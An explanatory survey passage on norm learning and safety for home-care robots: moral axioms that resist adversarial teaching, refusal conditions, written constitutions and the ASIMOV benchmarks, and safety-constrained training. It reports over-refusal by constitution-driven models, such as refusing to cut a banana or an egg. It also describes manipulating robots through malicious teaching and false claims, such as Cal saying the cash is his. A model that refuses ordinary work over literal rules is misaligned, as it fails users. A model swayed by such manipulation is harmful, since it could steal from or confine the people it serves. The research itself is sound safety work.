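Most of these systems learn from one kind of teaching, but people use more than one. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), people taught a simulated robot how to behave in a healthcare setting. They could tell it what to do or evaluate an action it proposed, and 89.5% of them used both methods. Their choice depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much it seemed to have learned. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) reports that people's growing trust in the robot also affected their choice.

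A robot that understands only instructions or only ratings would therefore miss much of what people try to teach it. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) designed a robot that learns a reward function from both, and showed that people could train it in a complex navigation task with norm-like constraints by mixing the two. Teachers can also help by giving feedback at the right level. The robot in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms it was allowed to enter, instead of commenting on every step inside them.

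Malle, Rosen and their co-authors want to use both kinds of teaching before a robot meets any patients. Researchers would first collect a starting set of norms from the community, training materials and hospital manuals. The robot would then play a "norm learning game", in text or virtual reality, where it proposes what to do and people from the community correct it. They might say it has misread the situation ("we aren't in the patient's room"), missed a norm ("you need the doctor's permission for this medicine") or given a norm the wrong weight.

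The game is especially good for teaching prohibitions, because the robot can propose something forbidden without harming anyone. The researchers had not yet tested the full system when they described it in 2020. They also want the robot to compare the feedback from all its teachers and ask about inconsistencies. If Cal approved of opening the drawer and everyone else objected, the robot would raise the disagreement before it entered the flat.

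## Fixed moral principles that overrule teachers

Checking with the community protects the resident only if the community objects to theft. Some researchers therefore want to give robots a few moral principles that no teacher can change, and let them learn everything else from people. Engineers then need a way to tell which norms are open to local opinion.

### Principles and conventions

A convention is a norm that holds only because a group has adopted it, such as taking off shoes indoors. A moral principle is a norm that people take to hold whatever a group or authority says, such as not harming others. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel set out to show that even young children see this difference. The leading view then was that they see all rules as alike and take "wrong" to mean little more than "likely to be punished".

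The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes Turiel's test. A child hears a short story in which, for example, someone pushes another child off a swing or calls a teacher by her first name. The researcher asks whether this was wrong and why, whether it would be all right if the head teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country. If the child says it would be wrong even with permission and in other places, the researcher counts the judgement as moral.

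Most children could tell moral rules from conventions by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. They thought a head teacher could allow children to call teachers by their first names but could not make it all right to push someone off a swing. They usually explained that pushing was wrong because of the harm it caused.

The test identifies which judgements people treat as moral, but not which are correct. A bigot may believe that his prejudice holds everywhere and that no authority could change it. The encyclopedia notes that some researchers in this field write as if passing the test made a judgement true.

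### Challenges to the distinction

Researchers disagree about whether the line falls in the same place in other cultures. In the 1980s Richard Shweder and colleagues questioned orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and Christians and Jews in Chicago. Both groups treated kicking a sleeping dog as a moral wrong. Only the Indian participants objected to an eldest son getting a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death. They treated this as a moral wrong too, although it seems to harm no one.

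Turiel and colleagues replied that these participants believed the meal would keep the father's soul from salvation. On this reading, the two groups agreed that harm is wrong but disagreed about what causes it. But two later studies asked people directly whether anyone was harmed, and some acts they called harmless still met the test's criteria for moral wrongs. The encyclopedia describes the question as open.

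In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked whether people still think harm is wrong when an authority allows it. Earlier studies had asked only about playground offences, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues recruited 1,635 adults online and gave each of them two versions of one story. In six of the nine stories, an authority forbade a harmful act in one version but not in the other. The table shows how many people said the act was OK.

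| Harmful act | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing soldiers in commando training | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

Many people therefore let an authority decide whether a harmful act was acceptable. But in four of the six stories, most people still called the act wrong when nobody had forbidden it. The comparison also has a weakness, because a teacher who spanks a pupil against the law and her principal's orders is disobedient as well as violent. Someone who doesn't object to spanking but thinks teachers should follow orders would give the same answers that seem to count against Turiel. The percentages don't show how many participants reasoned this way.

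Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, notes that two of the stories were about playground offences and gave similar results, so grown-up offences do not seem to explain the findings. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, doubts that the distinction matters much to philosophers who study moral judgement, because many researchers no longer think that moral judgement is a distinct kind of judgement.

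Engineers can give a robot fixed principles no matter how this dispute ends. For example, they can forbid a robot from abusing prisoners even if 15% of people would accept such abuse when nobody had banned it. But the findings weaken the claim that fixed principles merely record what everyone already believes.

### Why good teaching may be luck

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a machine which learns all its norms from people can be right only by luck. His doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), sets out the argument in full:

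1. Suppose a robot learns from honest teachers that it must not harm anyone, and that this norm is true.
2. If its teachers had been malicious, or joking, or tired, the same learning method would have taught it the opposite.
3. Very little else in the world would have to be different for this to happen.
4. The robot's belief is therefore true only by luck, and does not count as knowledge.

He compares such a robot to Gullible Joe, a character from the philosophy of knowledge who believes his friends when they tell him the moon is made of cheese. If the moon were made of cheese, Joe's belief would be true, but it still wouldn't count as knowledge.

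A robot cannot check a norm by observation, the way Joe could go and examine the moon, because its cameras show what happens and not what ought to happen. It can only justify one norm by a more basic one, and this chain has to stop somewhere. Olson stops it at a small set of moral principles, which he calls axioms.

The first step assumes that some moral norms are true regardless of what anyone believes, which many philosophers would dispute. But an engineer can accept a weaker version of the argument, that whatever makes harm wrong, a robot is unsafe if its refusal to harm people depends on who teaches it.

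One alternative is to train a model on carefully chosen examples of good conduct before the public interacts with it. Olson objects that later training could override these examples. A machine could quickly process millions of bad examples, which would take a person years or even lifetimes.

He calls his own proposal the norm-grounding problem. Given a principle $M$ and a body of factual knowledge $B$, the task is to prove a particular norm $N$:

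$$\{M\} \cup B \vdash N$$

Olson says that a robot has normative knowledge if it finds a proof for a norm, and a normative belief if it has only been told about the norm by people. A belief is good enough for a convention such as taking off one's shoes, which depends only on what the household wants.

### From a principle to a particular act

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a program that looks for such proofs. It starts from five principles they took from research on moral development. Four prohibit harming someone, hindering their freedom, hindering their access to resources, and being unfair. The fifth is an obligation to help.

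These principles are very general, so the program needs a way to apply them to particular acts. It uses the same idea as the robot that extended a ban on opening the drawer to opening it in search of cash. If every case of $x$ is also a case of $y$, and $y$ is impermissible, then $x$ is impermissible too:

$$\text{if } x \Rightarrow y, \text{ then } \mathrm{IMP}(y) \Rightarrow \mathrm{IMP}(x)$$

Forbidding a robot to harm people means requiring it not to harm them, so the ban covers every kind of harm. A ban on harming people anywhere also covers harming them in a coffee shop, so a teacher cannot create an exception for coffee shops.

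Olson and Forbus show how the program works out that it is wrong to kick a dog:

1. Someone asks the program for the moral status of kicking a dog.
2. The program looks up its principles and finds that harming an agent is impermissible.
3. It sets up an imaginary scene with a kick, someone who does the kicking, and a dog that the kick harms.
4. It tries to prove that someone in this scene is harming an agent. Its knowledge base classes dogs as agents, and kicking an agent as a way of harming one, so the proof succeeds.
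5. Kicking a dog is therefore a case of harming an agent, and the program concludes that it is impermissible.

The facts in the fourth step only describe what dogs and kicks are. The moral judgement that harming is wrong comes from the principle. The conclusion can therefore change when the facts do. Olson's example is drunk driving, which is wrong because it is likely to harm people. Driving drunk in a video game harms nobody, so the same principle would not forbid it.

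### A gate for testimony

The program also learns from what people tell it, and pools their statements with Dempster-Shafer theory. This gives it a record of what a community believes. To decide what it should itself treat as right or wrong, it applies a gate:

1. It tries to derive a status for the act from its principles.
2. If it succeeds, it adopts that status and ignores what people have said.
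3. If it cannot derive any status, it adopts the community's norm.

For shoes indoors, the program finds no principle that applies, so it does as the household asks. In the earlier calculation, Cal persuaded a robot that taking cash was optional by repeating his claim the next day. If that robot had this gate and could prove that taking the resident's money without her consent hinders her access to resources, it would treat the theft as impermissible, however often Cal repeated his claim and even if five other visitors agreed with him.

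The gate would also block the frightened daughter from teaching the robot to lock her mother in, because locking someone in hinders her freedom whatever the motive. Checks on the daughter's honesty and reliability would not catch this, since she is sincere and may have an excellent record as a teacher.

Engineers would have to word the facts carefully, as Ana's errand to pay the hairdresser shows. If they wrote that taking money from someone's drawer always hinders that person's access to resources, the program would forbid the errand too. The resident could not lift the ban by explaining that she had asked Ana to go, because it would apply even when the owner agrees.

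Cal could also bypass the gate by claiming that the cash is his, as he could with Tan and colleagues' robot. If the robot accepted this claim, no principle would apply, and it would again count his statement that he may take the money.

The gate's exact definition also matters. In the 2023 version, testimony counts only if the program cannot derive any status for the act. The later, formal definition in Olson's dissertation requires only that the program cannot derive the same status that people have stated. Suppose the program has proved that taking the cash is impermissible, and Cal's friends tell it that taking the cash is obligatory. Read literally, the later definition would let their testimony count, because the program has not proved that taking the cash is obligatory. The program would then accept both conclusions. Olson clearly intends the principles to overrule testimony, so this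 is probably a mistake, but engineers should use the 2023 version.

### The Inverted World

In his 2022 paper, Olson proposed turning Turiel's question about authority into a test for machines. Researchers would train a program on data with every moral evaluation reversed. A good program would revise its judgements about conventions but keep its moral judgements.

Olson and Forbus ran a test of this kind a year later. They collected 133 descriptions of wrongdoing from earlier studies with people and removed duplicates, leaving 109. Of these, 34 were moral, such as hitting someone, and 75 were conventional, such as eating with one's fingers. They then reversed every label to create what they call the Inverted World, where people say one ought to hit others and eat with one's fingers. They trained two versions of the program on the reversed labels, one with the five principles and one without.

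| Correct answers after reversed training | With principles | Without principles |
|---|---|---|
| All moral cases | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Moral cases that rest on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral cases that rest on an obligation | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

For a convention, the correct answer was the one accepted in the Inverted World, since a newcomer has no moral reason not to join in when everyone there slurps soup from the bowl. With principles, the program got one convention wrong because it classed talking back to a teacher as a kind of harm and refused to accept it.

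The researchers also checked the program's reasons, and in 26 of its 28 correct moral judgements it relied on the principle they expected. In one of the other two, it made the minor mistake of classing coercion with a gun as harm instead of a restriction of freedom. With the normal labels, both versions judged every case correctly.

The contrast between 28 and 0 is less impressive than it looks. A program that learns only from testimony, and receives only reversed testimony, will give reversed answers. Once the other version has derived a prohibition, the gate prevents any testimony from changing it. The experiment really tested whether the program could connect the moral cases to its principles without also connecting the conventions to them.

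It did this well for prohibitions, but it had a lot of help. Where the earlier studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their principles. They also added missing concepts to the knowledge base by hand. Olson's dissertation reports the same results with seven principles, including two new ones against lying and breaking agreements. It also reports that the preparation involved adding 120 facts and 20 rules. A programmer had to think of one rule, for example, to have the system correctly treat banishing someone because of a disability as discrimination.

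The test shows that a few principles can block reversed moral teaching and leave conventions almost untouched, provided that the program already has the relevant facts. It is hard to say how well the method would work in a real home without a further test on acts that nobody had prepared the program for. The program also answered questions in formal logic and did not control a robot. A home-care robot would first have to recognise from its camera images that the paper in its gripper is money, and that the money belongs to someone who has not agreed to give it up.

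### Duties to help

The program failed six of the seven cases that rested on an obligation because obligations extend only to more general behaviour, as in the earlier helmet example. Suppose that of 100 things the robot could do this evening, five would harm someone and ten would help someone. A ban on harming rules out all five, but a duty to help requires at least one of the ten without specifying which. The robot could therefore satisfy the duty by bringing Ben a glass of water while the resident lay on the floor with a broken hip.

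The program therefore cannot derive "one must help an injured person" from "one must help". If Cal told it never to call for help after a fall, it would find no principle against this and would accept his instruction. For a home-care robot, this gap is at least as serious as the theft.

Olson and Forbus relate this to Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which state exactly what to do or avoid, and imperfect duties, which need judgement about when and how much to do. One of the two remedies they suggest is for engineers to write more specific obligations. In the dissertation, Olson gives the example of a duty to help someone who is unconscious. This would work for emergencies that engineers can foresee, such as a fall.

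The program could also account for what happens if nobody helps. If leaving the resident on the floor makes her injury worse, the robot could count this as harming her, and the ban on harm would then apply. This seems the better remedy because it uses the prohibitions, which worked in the test. But it would need a limit, because almost anything the robot does means not helping someone somewhere, and a robot that counted every omission as harm could never do anything permissible.

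### The surgeon's cut

Fixed principles can also be too strict. A surgeon has to cut a patient open to cure her, and cutting someone is a kind of harm. If the surgeon is obliged to cure the patient this way, the program can derive that harming is obligatory, which contradicts its principle that harming is impermissible.

Olson and Forbus reply that such a contradiction is useful because it reveals a moral dilemma. People or programs can then compare the degrees of harm, or find a way to remove the dilemma, as the inventors of anaesthesia did. In his dissertation, Olson considers conceding more by treating the results as reasons for or against an act and leaving the final judgement to a person. He lists overly strict judgements among the problems he has yet to solve.

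A nurse might teach a home-care robot to remove a dressing, which hurts. A robot that treated all pain as forbidden harm would reject her lesson, and the wound could become infected. Engineers could rewrite the principle to forbid only harm without consent. The robot could then remove the dressing if the patient agreed, but it would be forbidden to give emergency treatment to someone unconscious.

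Treating principles as reasons avoids this rigidity, but it makes them a weaker check on teachers. If other considerations can outweigh a principle, someone has to weigh them, and in the afternoon that might be Cal. A sensible compromise would be for the robot to refuse by default and accept exceptions only from the resident or people she has named.

### When the principles are mistaken

The most serious objection is that the principles are also just something people have told the robot. The engineers who write them could be wrong or prejudiced, so the robot would depend on luck in its engineers instead of its teachers. Olson raises this objection himself and answers that the principles should be few and very abstract, so that they depend less on the outlook of one society. He adds that the people who write them should choose as if they did not know their own place in society, an idea from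 the philosopher John Rawls. He concedes that this may not fully defeat the objection.

Most people can agree that one must not harm others or treat them unfairly, because these abstract principles leave so much open. They still disagree about what counts as harm. Olson and Forbus hold that eating chicken after a funeral violates a convention at most, while Shweder's Indian participants believed that it harmed the father's soul. Both sides could accept the principle against harm, so a programmer who leaves souls out of the knowledge base has settled the dispute without changing any of the five principles. That may well be the right decision, but the people who live with the robot might disagree.

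Mistakes are also hard to correct, because the gate that blocks Cal blocks everyone else. Once the program had classed talking back to a teacher as harm, no amount of testimony could change that. This error was trivial, but a serious one could be just as hard for a community to correct. Engineers would need some way to revise the principles and the facts after the robot has left the factory, without letting every visitor do the same. Who should be allowed to make these changes is a separate question.

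### The knowledge needed to recognise harm

A robot with perfect principles can still apply them only as far as its factual knowledge allows. It might know that hitting is harmful but not that a loose rug is dangerous for someone with a walking frame. Olson accepts that acquiring this knowledge takes a great deal of experience of the world. He sees an advantage in keeping facts separate from principles, because the robot can go on learning facts from data while its principles stay fixed. By contrast, a model that learns from examples labelled "right" and "wrong" has to learn facts and values together.

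Nobody could write down every relevant fact by hand, so Olson and Forbus plan to explore hybrids of logical reasoning and learned models, which could draw on much more everyday knowledge. A language model might supply the fact that loose rugs cause falls, and the program could then derive that the robot must not leave one in the resident's path.

But learned models also make prejudiced claims about people. In tests by Azeem and colleagues, Mistral 7B rated Muslim people as high security risks. If a robot accepted this as fact, it could reason that letting in a Muslim carer exposes the resident to harm, and conclude that it must keep the carer out. The robot would discriminate even though its principle was sound and its logic valid, and the gate would stop Ana from talking it out of its conclusion. To prevent this, people would need a way to dispute the robot's facts, even though they cannot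 change its principles. The robot would then also have to decide whose corrections to believe, since Cal would dispute its facts too, by claiming that the cash is his.

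## Refusing instructions and checking actions against written rules

A robot can decline to learn from bad teaching. It can also refuse an instruction when someone gives it, or stop while carrying it out.

Some harmful behaviours, once learned, need no instruction to set them off, so a robot can prevent them only by declining to learn them. For example, if a carer has taught the robot to follow foreign visitors round the flat, it does so whenever one arrives, without being given an instruction it could refuse.

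A robot can also cause harm with skills it ought to learn. In the Scientific American essay *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, Scheutz imagines someone telling a kitchen robot to lift a knife and walk forward while it stands behind a chef. Both skills are useful, so the robot has to notice the danger when it receives the instruction. In another example, a distracted owner tells a robot to run the waste disposal unit while spoons and knives are stuck in it.

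Being able to stop lets a robot respond to changes after it has accepted an instruction, as when the resident steps into its path. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company designed its robot models to stop work when they detect a person entering their area, but it does not offer this as a guaranteed safety-rated system. A collision check would not prevent Cal's theft, because the theft involves no physical contact with anyone. Stopping can also do harm, for instance if the robot is halfway through helping the resident out of her chair.

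### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an instruction must meet before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Ability: the robot is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: the robot can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Role: the speaker's role obliges the robot to do it.
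5. Permissibility: doing it violates no norm.

Their program combines role and permissibility in one rule:

$$\mathrm{obl}(\alpha,\varphi)\wedge\neg\,\mathrm{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi)\Rightarrow\mathrm{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to achieve it and has no permission to leave it undone. A supervisor can oblige the robot to do ordinary tasks, but only an administrator can oblige it to do reserved ones. The robot has permission to leave a task undone if the task could harm anyone, including the robot.

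In their demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands near the edge of a table. It sits down and stands up when a person tells it to. The person then tells it to walk forward. The robot knows how to walk, the speaker has the right role, and nothing in its memory marks walking as unsafe, so it adopts the goal. Its walking program switches on the sonar, finds nothing to stand on ahead and stops. The robot replies that it cannot walk forward because there is no support, and stores that fact.

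When the person repeats the instruction, the robot can use the stored fact to work out that walking might harm it. The permissibility check now fails before the robot tries to move, so the robot answers that walking is unsafe. The person says, "I will catch you." The program allows exceptions to its rule about edges, so the robot accepts this and walks forward when told again.

Ackerman, in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, points out that when the robot states its reason for refusing, the person learns which condition failed and can supply what is missing. In a similar demonstration, the robot refuses to walk into a wall until the person explains that the wall isn't solid.

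The robot did not check whether the person could catch it or intended to. The rule about harm is also very broad. Carrying hot tea could harm someone, so a practical system would have to consider how likely the harm is. Briggs and Scheutz present the work as a proof of concept. They had written the explanations for each kind of failure by hand and were still planning user tests.

### Cal's request

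Suppose Cal tells the home-care robot to take the cash from the drawer and give it to him.

| Condition | Does Cal's request meet it? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, because he has taught the robot the movements |
| Ability | Yes, because the gripper can open the drawer and hold banknotes |
| Priority and timing | Yes, if the robot has nothing more urgent to do |
| Role | No, if the robot treats him as a visitor, but yes if it obeys any adult |
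| Permissibility | No, but only if the robot has a rule from which it can conclude that taking the cash harms the resident |

The role check is probably the simpler protection, because it doesn't require the robot to understand money or theft. Engineers could let only the resident and people she has named tell the robot to open the cash drawer, and still let a visitor ask for a glass of water. But the role check would not stop the robot from opening a neighbour's letters if the resident ordered it to, so the robot needs the permissibility check as well.

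Giving a reason carries a risk. If the robot explains that the money belongs to the resident, Cal knows which lie to tell. If the robot then believed him as readily as the other robot believed "I will catch you", it would hand over the cash. The risk is smaller if the robot accepts exceptions only from the resident or people she has named, as suggested earlier for fixed principles.

### How a robot's reply can change people's judgements

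A robot's reply to an improper request may affect people even if the robot never carries out the request. Many language systems ask for clarification as soon as they notice an ambiguity, before they check whether the request is permissible. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, found that even DIARC, the software Briggs and Scheutz used, did this. If someone with no right to it asked for "the money" and the robot replied, "The notes or the coins?", the robot would seem willing to hand over one or the other.

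Jackson and Williams tested the effect of such replies on 58 American adults recruited online. All watched a video in which the humanoid robot Pepper tells a person in a laboratory that a colleague's experiment has been running on a computer all night. They then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible), and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it.

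In a second video, 29 participants saw the person ask the robot to inspect "the computer", and the other 29 saw the person ask it to knock "the computer" over. In both versions, the robot asked whether it should do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right. All participants then answered the same two questions again.

At first, participants thought knocking over a computer was clearly wrong, with an average rating of about 2. Those who saw the second request then moved towards "permissible" by about one standard deviation more than the others, a large effect. The Bayes factor was 310 for their own judgement and 331 for what they thought the robot believed, meaning that the data were more than 300 times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none. Two earlier studies with written dialogues had found similar shifts.

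The experiment doesn't show that the robot's reply caused the shift. The comparison group never heard anyone propose knocking over a computer, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request, or just thinking about the idea again, could have been enough. A third group in which the robot refused would have helped separate these explanations. Participants may also have concluded that the computer was no longer important, which would change their view of the facts rather than their morals. The researchers asked about judgements straight after the video, so it is unclear whether the shift lasts or affects behaviour.

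Even so, checking whether an action is permissible before asking for details is an obvious improvement, especially for a robot that learns norms from its household. If its replies made Ben more tolerant of theft, it could later learn that tolerance from him. Jackson and Williams plan to compare possible replies, from "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" to an outright rebuke. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) likewise argue in *Why and how robots should say 'no'* that the wording of a refusal matters.

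### Written constitutions

Briggs and Scheutz wrote their rules in formal logic, but a robot run by a large model can use rules in ordinary English. Engineers put these rules, which they call a constitution, at the start of the model's prompt and ask the model whether an instruction violates them. In 2024 Google DeepMind used a constitution written by people in AutoRT, a system in which a language model controlled robots and criticised its own plans. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) consider human-written rules limited because they miss many unusual dangers.

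They therefore use AI models to generate rules from pictures:

1. A model looks at an ordinary scene from a home or office and suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table. An image generator adds it to the picture.
2. The model invents situations and instructions for the new picture, some harmless and some dangerous, and writes rules that would prevent the dangerous ones. One such rule is never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.
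3. A merging program goes through the resulting list and keeps a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it creates no ethical conflict.
4. A model looks for a case in which following a rule would be wrong, and amends the rule to deal with it. It can repeat this step many times.

The amending step offers a way to resolve the surgeon's dilemma that Olson and Forbus's program had difficulty with. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being. The model amended the law to say that the robot should minimise harm, so that the robot could perform surgery.

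The researchers score a constitution with their ASIMOV benchmark, which contains pictures with instructions, situations based on hospital injury reports, and moral dilemmas. People judged which instructions were undesirable, and a constitution's score is the share of cases in which the model's verdict agrees with theirs. The researchers also repeated the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution. This shows how much the score depends on the written rules instead of the model's own judgement.

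| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average with a constitution was 84.3%, compared with 58.6% without one, but most of that difference comes from the reversed test. In normal use, the best constitution added only about four percentage points. Even that comparison favours the constitution, because the model without one had to answer a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The researchers also compared 339 constitutions, so some of the best one's lead is probably due to chance.

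Specific rules did better in the reversed test because they leave less to interpretation. Models with good and bad values will read "do not leave the fenced area" the same way, but they will read "do what a good person would do" differently. The highest-scoring constitution has about 298,000 characters, which is too long for most people to check and long enough to slow the robot down. The 32-rule version is 24 times shorter and scored only two points lower. Amending the Three Laws made them worse, so engineers need to test each amendment.

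Literal readings cause some odd refusals. In a live trial with a camera, the model refused to cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items, and an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. Another generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. This would be sensible in some hospitals but would make a home-care robot nearly useless. Sermanet and colleagues therefore want people to review and edit a constitution for each setting.

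One of the generated constitutions includes the rule "respect the privacy and property of others". This would give the robot a reason to refuse Cal, if it knows whose money it is. The researchers describe a similar problem in which someone tells a robot to deliver the cake on its back, but the cake is a bomb. No constitution can help if the robot has no trustworthy information about the package.

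They also propose running the check in a separate "safety brain", so that someone who manipulates the main model doesn't automatically control the check. They tested part of this idea on seven dangerous instructions to a self-driving car, such as running a red light. Without a constitution or special prompting, the checking model caught five. It caught all seven with some constitutions, but also without one when the researchers prompted it to reason step by step and warned it about manipulation. Seven cases are too few to show which safeguard works best.

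### Training under safety costs

A constitution checks an instruction without changing how the robot moves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, instead train a vision-language-action model to keep its movements within safety limits. The policy $\pi_\theta$ earns a reward for completing tasks, and each kind of violation $i$ has a cost $c_i$, usually one point per violation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $J(\pi_\theta)$ that keeps every expected cost within a limit $b_i$:

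$$\max_\theta J(\pi_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\right]\le b_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

A standard way to solve this is to give each cost an adjustable price $\lambda_i$:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\left[-J(\pi_\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\big(J_{c_i}(\pi_\theta)-b_i\big)\right]$$

If the robot exceeds a limit, training raises the penalty until exceeding it is no longer worthwhile. In the earlier rescue robot example, an engineer had to guess a penalty high enough to stop the robot from injuring people. Here training finds the penalty, but the engineer still has to define what the limit measures and choose its value.

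Suppose the robot earns 10 points for taking a fast route, where it bumps the resident's chair on half its trips, and 8 points for a slow route, where it never bumps the chair. The limit is an average of 0.1 bumps per trip. With a penalty of 1 point per bump, the fast route averages $10-0.5=9.5$ points, so the robot prefers it and exceeds the limit. The penalty then rises to 4 points, at which both routes average 8. To earn the most points within the limit, the robot takes the fast route on 20% of trips, which averages 8.4 points before penalties. It still bumps the chair on one trip in ten, because the limit applies to the average and not to each trip.

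Zhang and colleagues trained their model in simulated homes with hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects, a knife on the edge of a table and a hot stove. They set the limit on safety cost at 20% of the level reached by FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for task success. They also tested a version of FLaRe that subtracts safety costs from the reward. The table shows each method's success rate, followed by its average safety cost per attempt.

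| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with costs subtracted | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Compared with FLaRe, SafeVLA reduced the total cost over the three tasks by 84% and raised success by about three percentage points on average. Safety and success don't always conflict, since a robot that keeps hitting a corner is also unlikely to reach its goal. But lowering the limit from 20% to 10% appeared to reduce success slightly, and subtracting the costs from the reward reduced success sharply on the hardest task.

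The model also did worse when the researchers trained it in simple one-room scenes without the hazards. Its cost at finding objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and its success rate fell to 64.5%. The full version behaved well even on nearly impossible tasks, where its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation, although the researchers also showed the trained robot avoiding obstacles in a real pick-up task.

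Simulation is popular partly because a robot that learns by trial and error must make mistakes. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that physical trials are expensive and that unsafe ones have physical consequences, unlike errors in a language model's text. *SafeDojo* (2026) reduces this problem by training a robot on predicted video. A model forecasts what the camera would see after each action and estimates the risk of a collision, so the robot can practise without hitting anything.

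Other successors address the weakness shown by the chair example. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training treats safety as a soft goal and enforces no firm boundary once the robot is acting, so it adds a separate layer that applies explicit constraints while the robot moves. *ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps the safety training but learns to estimate which situations are still safe. The robot pursues its task in those situations, but near their limits it concentrates on getting back to safety. Across five benchmarks, its developers report 57% lower safety costs than SafeVLA on average, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher.

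These methods reduce only the harms that someone has defined as costs. Cal's theft breaks nothing and hits nobody, so its cost would be zero under the hazards in SafeVLA. A robot trained this way might still steal, but take more care not to knock over the resident's lamp.

### Judging a scene and moving safely

A written rule could catch the theft, but judging a described scene correctly does not ensure that a robot moves safely. A model may classify holding hot tea over the resident's lap as unsafe, yet the robot's arm may still swing the cup there. To act on the rule, the robot has to recognise the danger through its cameras, work out what its body can do and react in time.

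Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested several of these abilities with ASIMOV-2.0, an upgrade of the benchmark. The leading models of September 2025 did well on written scenes, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the most likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. They were worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for predicting how an action would change the risk and 66% for predicting how severe an injury could still be afterwards.

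The models did even worse on video than on text. Their accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, though it dropped much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones.

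The models had particular trouble with the limits of a robot's body. In one test, a model was given a limit, such as that its robot could not lift more than 20 kg, and had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke the limit, depending on the model. Training can help: a robotics model that Jindal and colleagues trained on just 200 extra examples broke the limits less often than any of the major models.

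Newer models may have closed some of these gaps. Even the video and picture tests asked only for answers about scenes, and no robot had to move. They therefore support the objection, but they don't measure how often a robot moves unsafely after a correct judgement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind robot model that reasons about safety before it acts, with separate low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions, so its developers don't rely on judgement alone either.

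Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July, a benchmark that comes closer to testing action. According to Forkast, it measures whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls (commands to other software) and whether it asks for human help when unsure. Google claims in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that its new model shows significant gains in following safety instructions and in tests involving people near the robot.

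*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, calls the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark necessary but insufficient. According to the proposal, the benchmark tests a model under set conditions, but does not certify the whole robot or determine what a particular robot may do in a given place. In the resident's flat, someone would still have to specify who may send the robot to the cash drawer.

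## Who decides the standard

Whoever specifies who may send the robot to the cash drawer also decides the matter for people who might see it differently. According to the following argument, this is unavoidable:

1. To reject a teacher's lesson, a robot needs a standard that is not the teacher's.
2. Every such standard has authors.
3. Reasonable people disagree about what the standard should be.
4. Where people share a robot, it can follow only one standard on a given matter.
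5. Therefore, some people's judgement will bind others who disagree.

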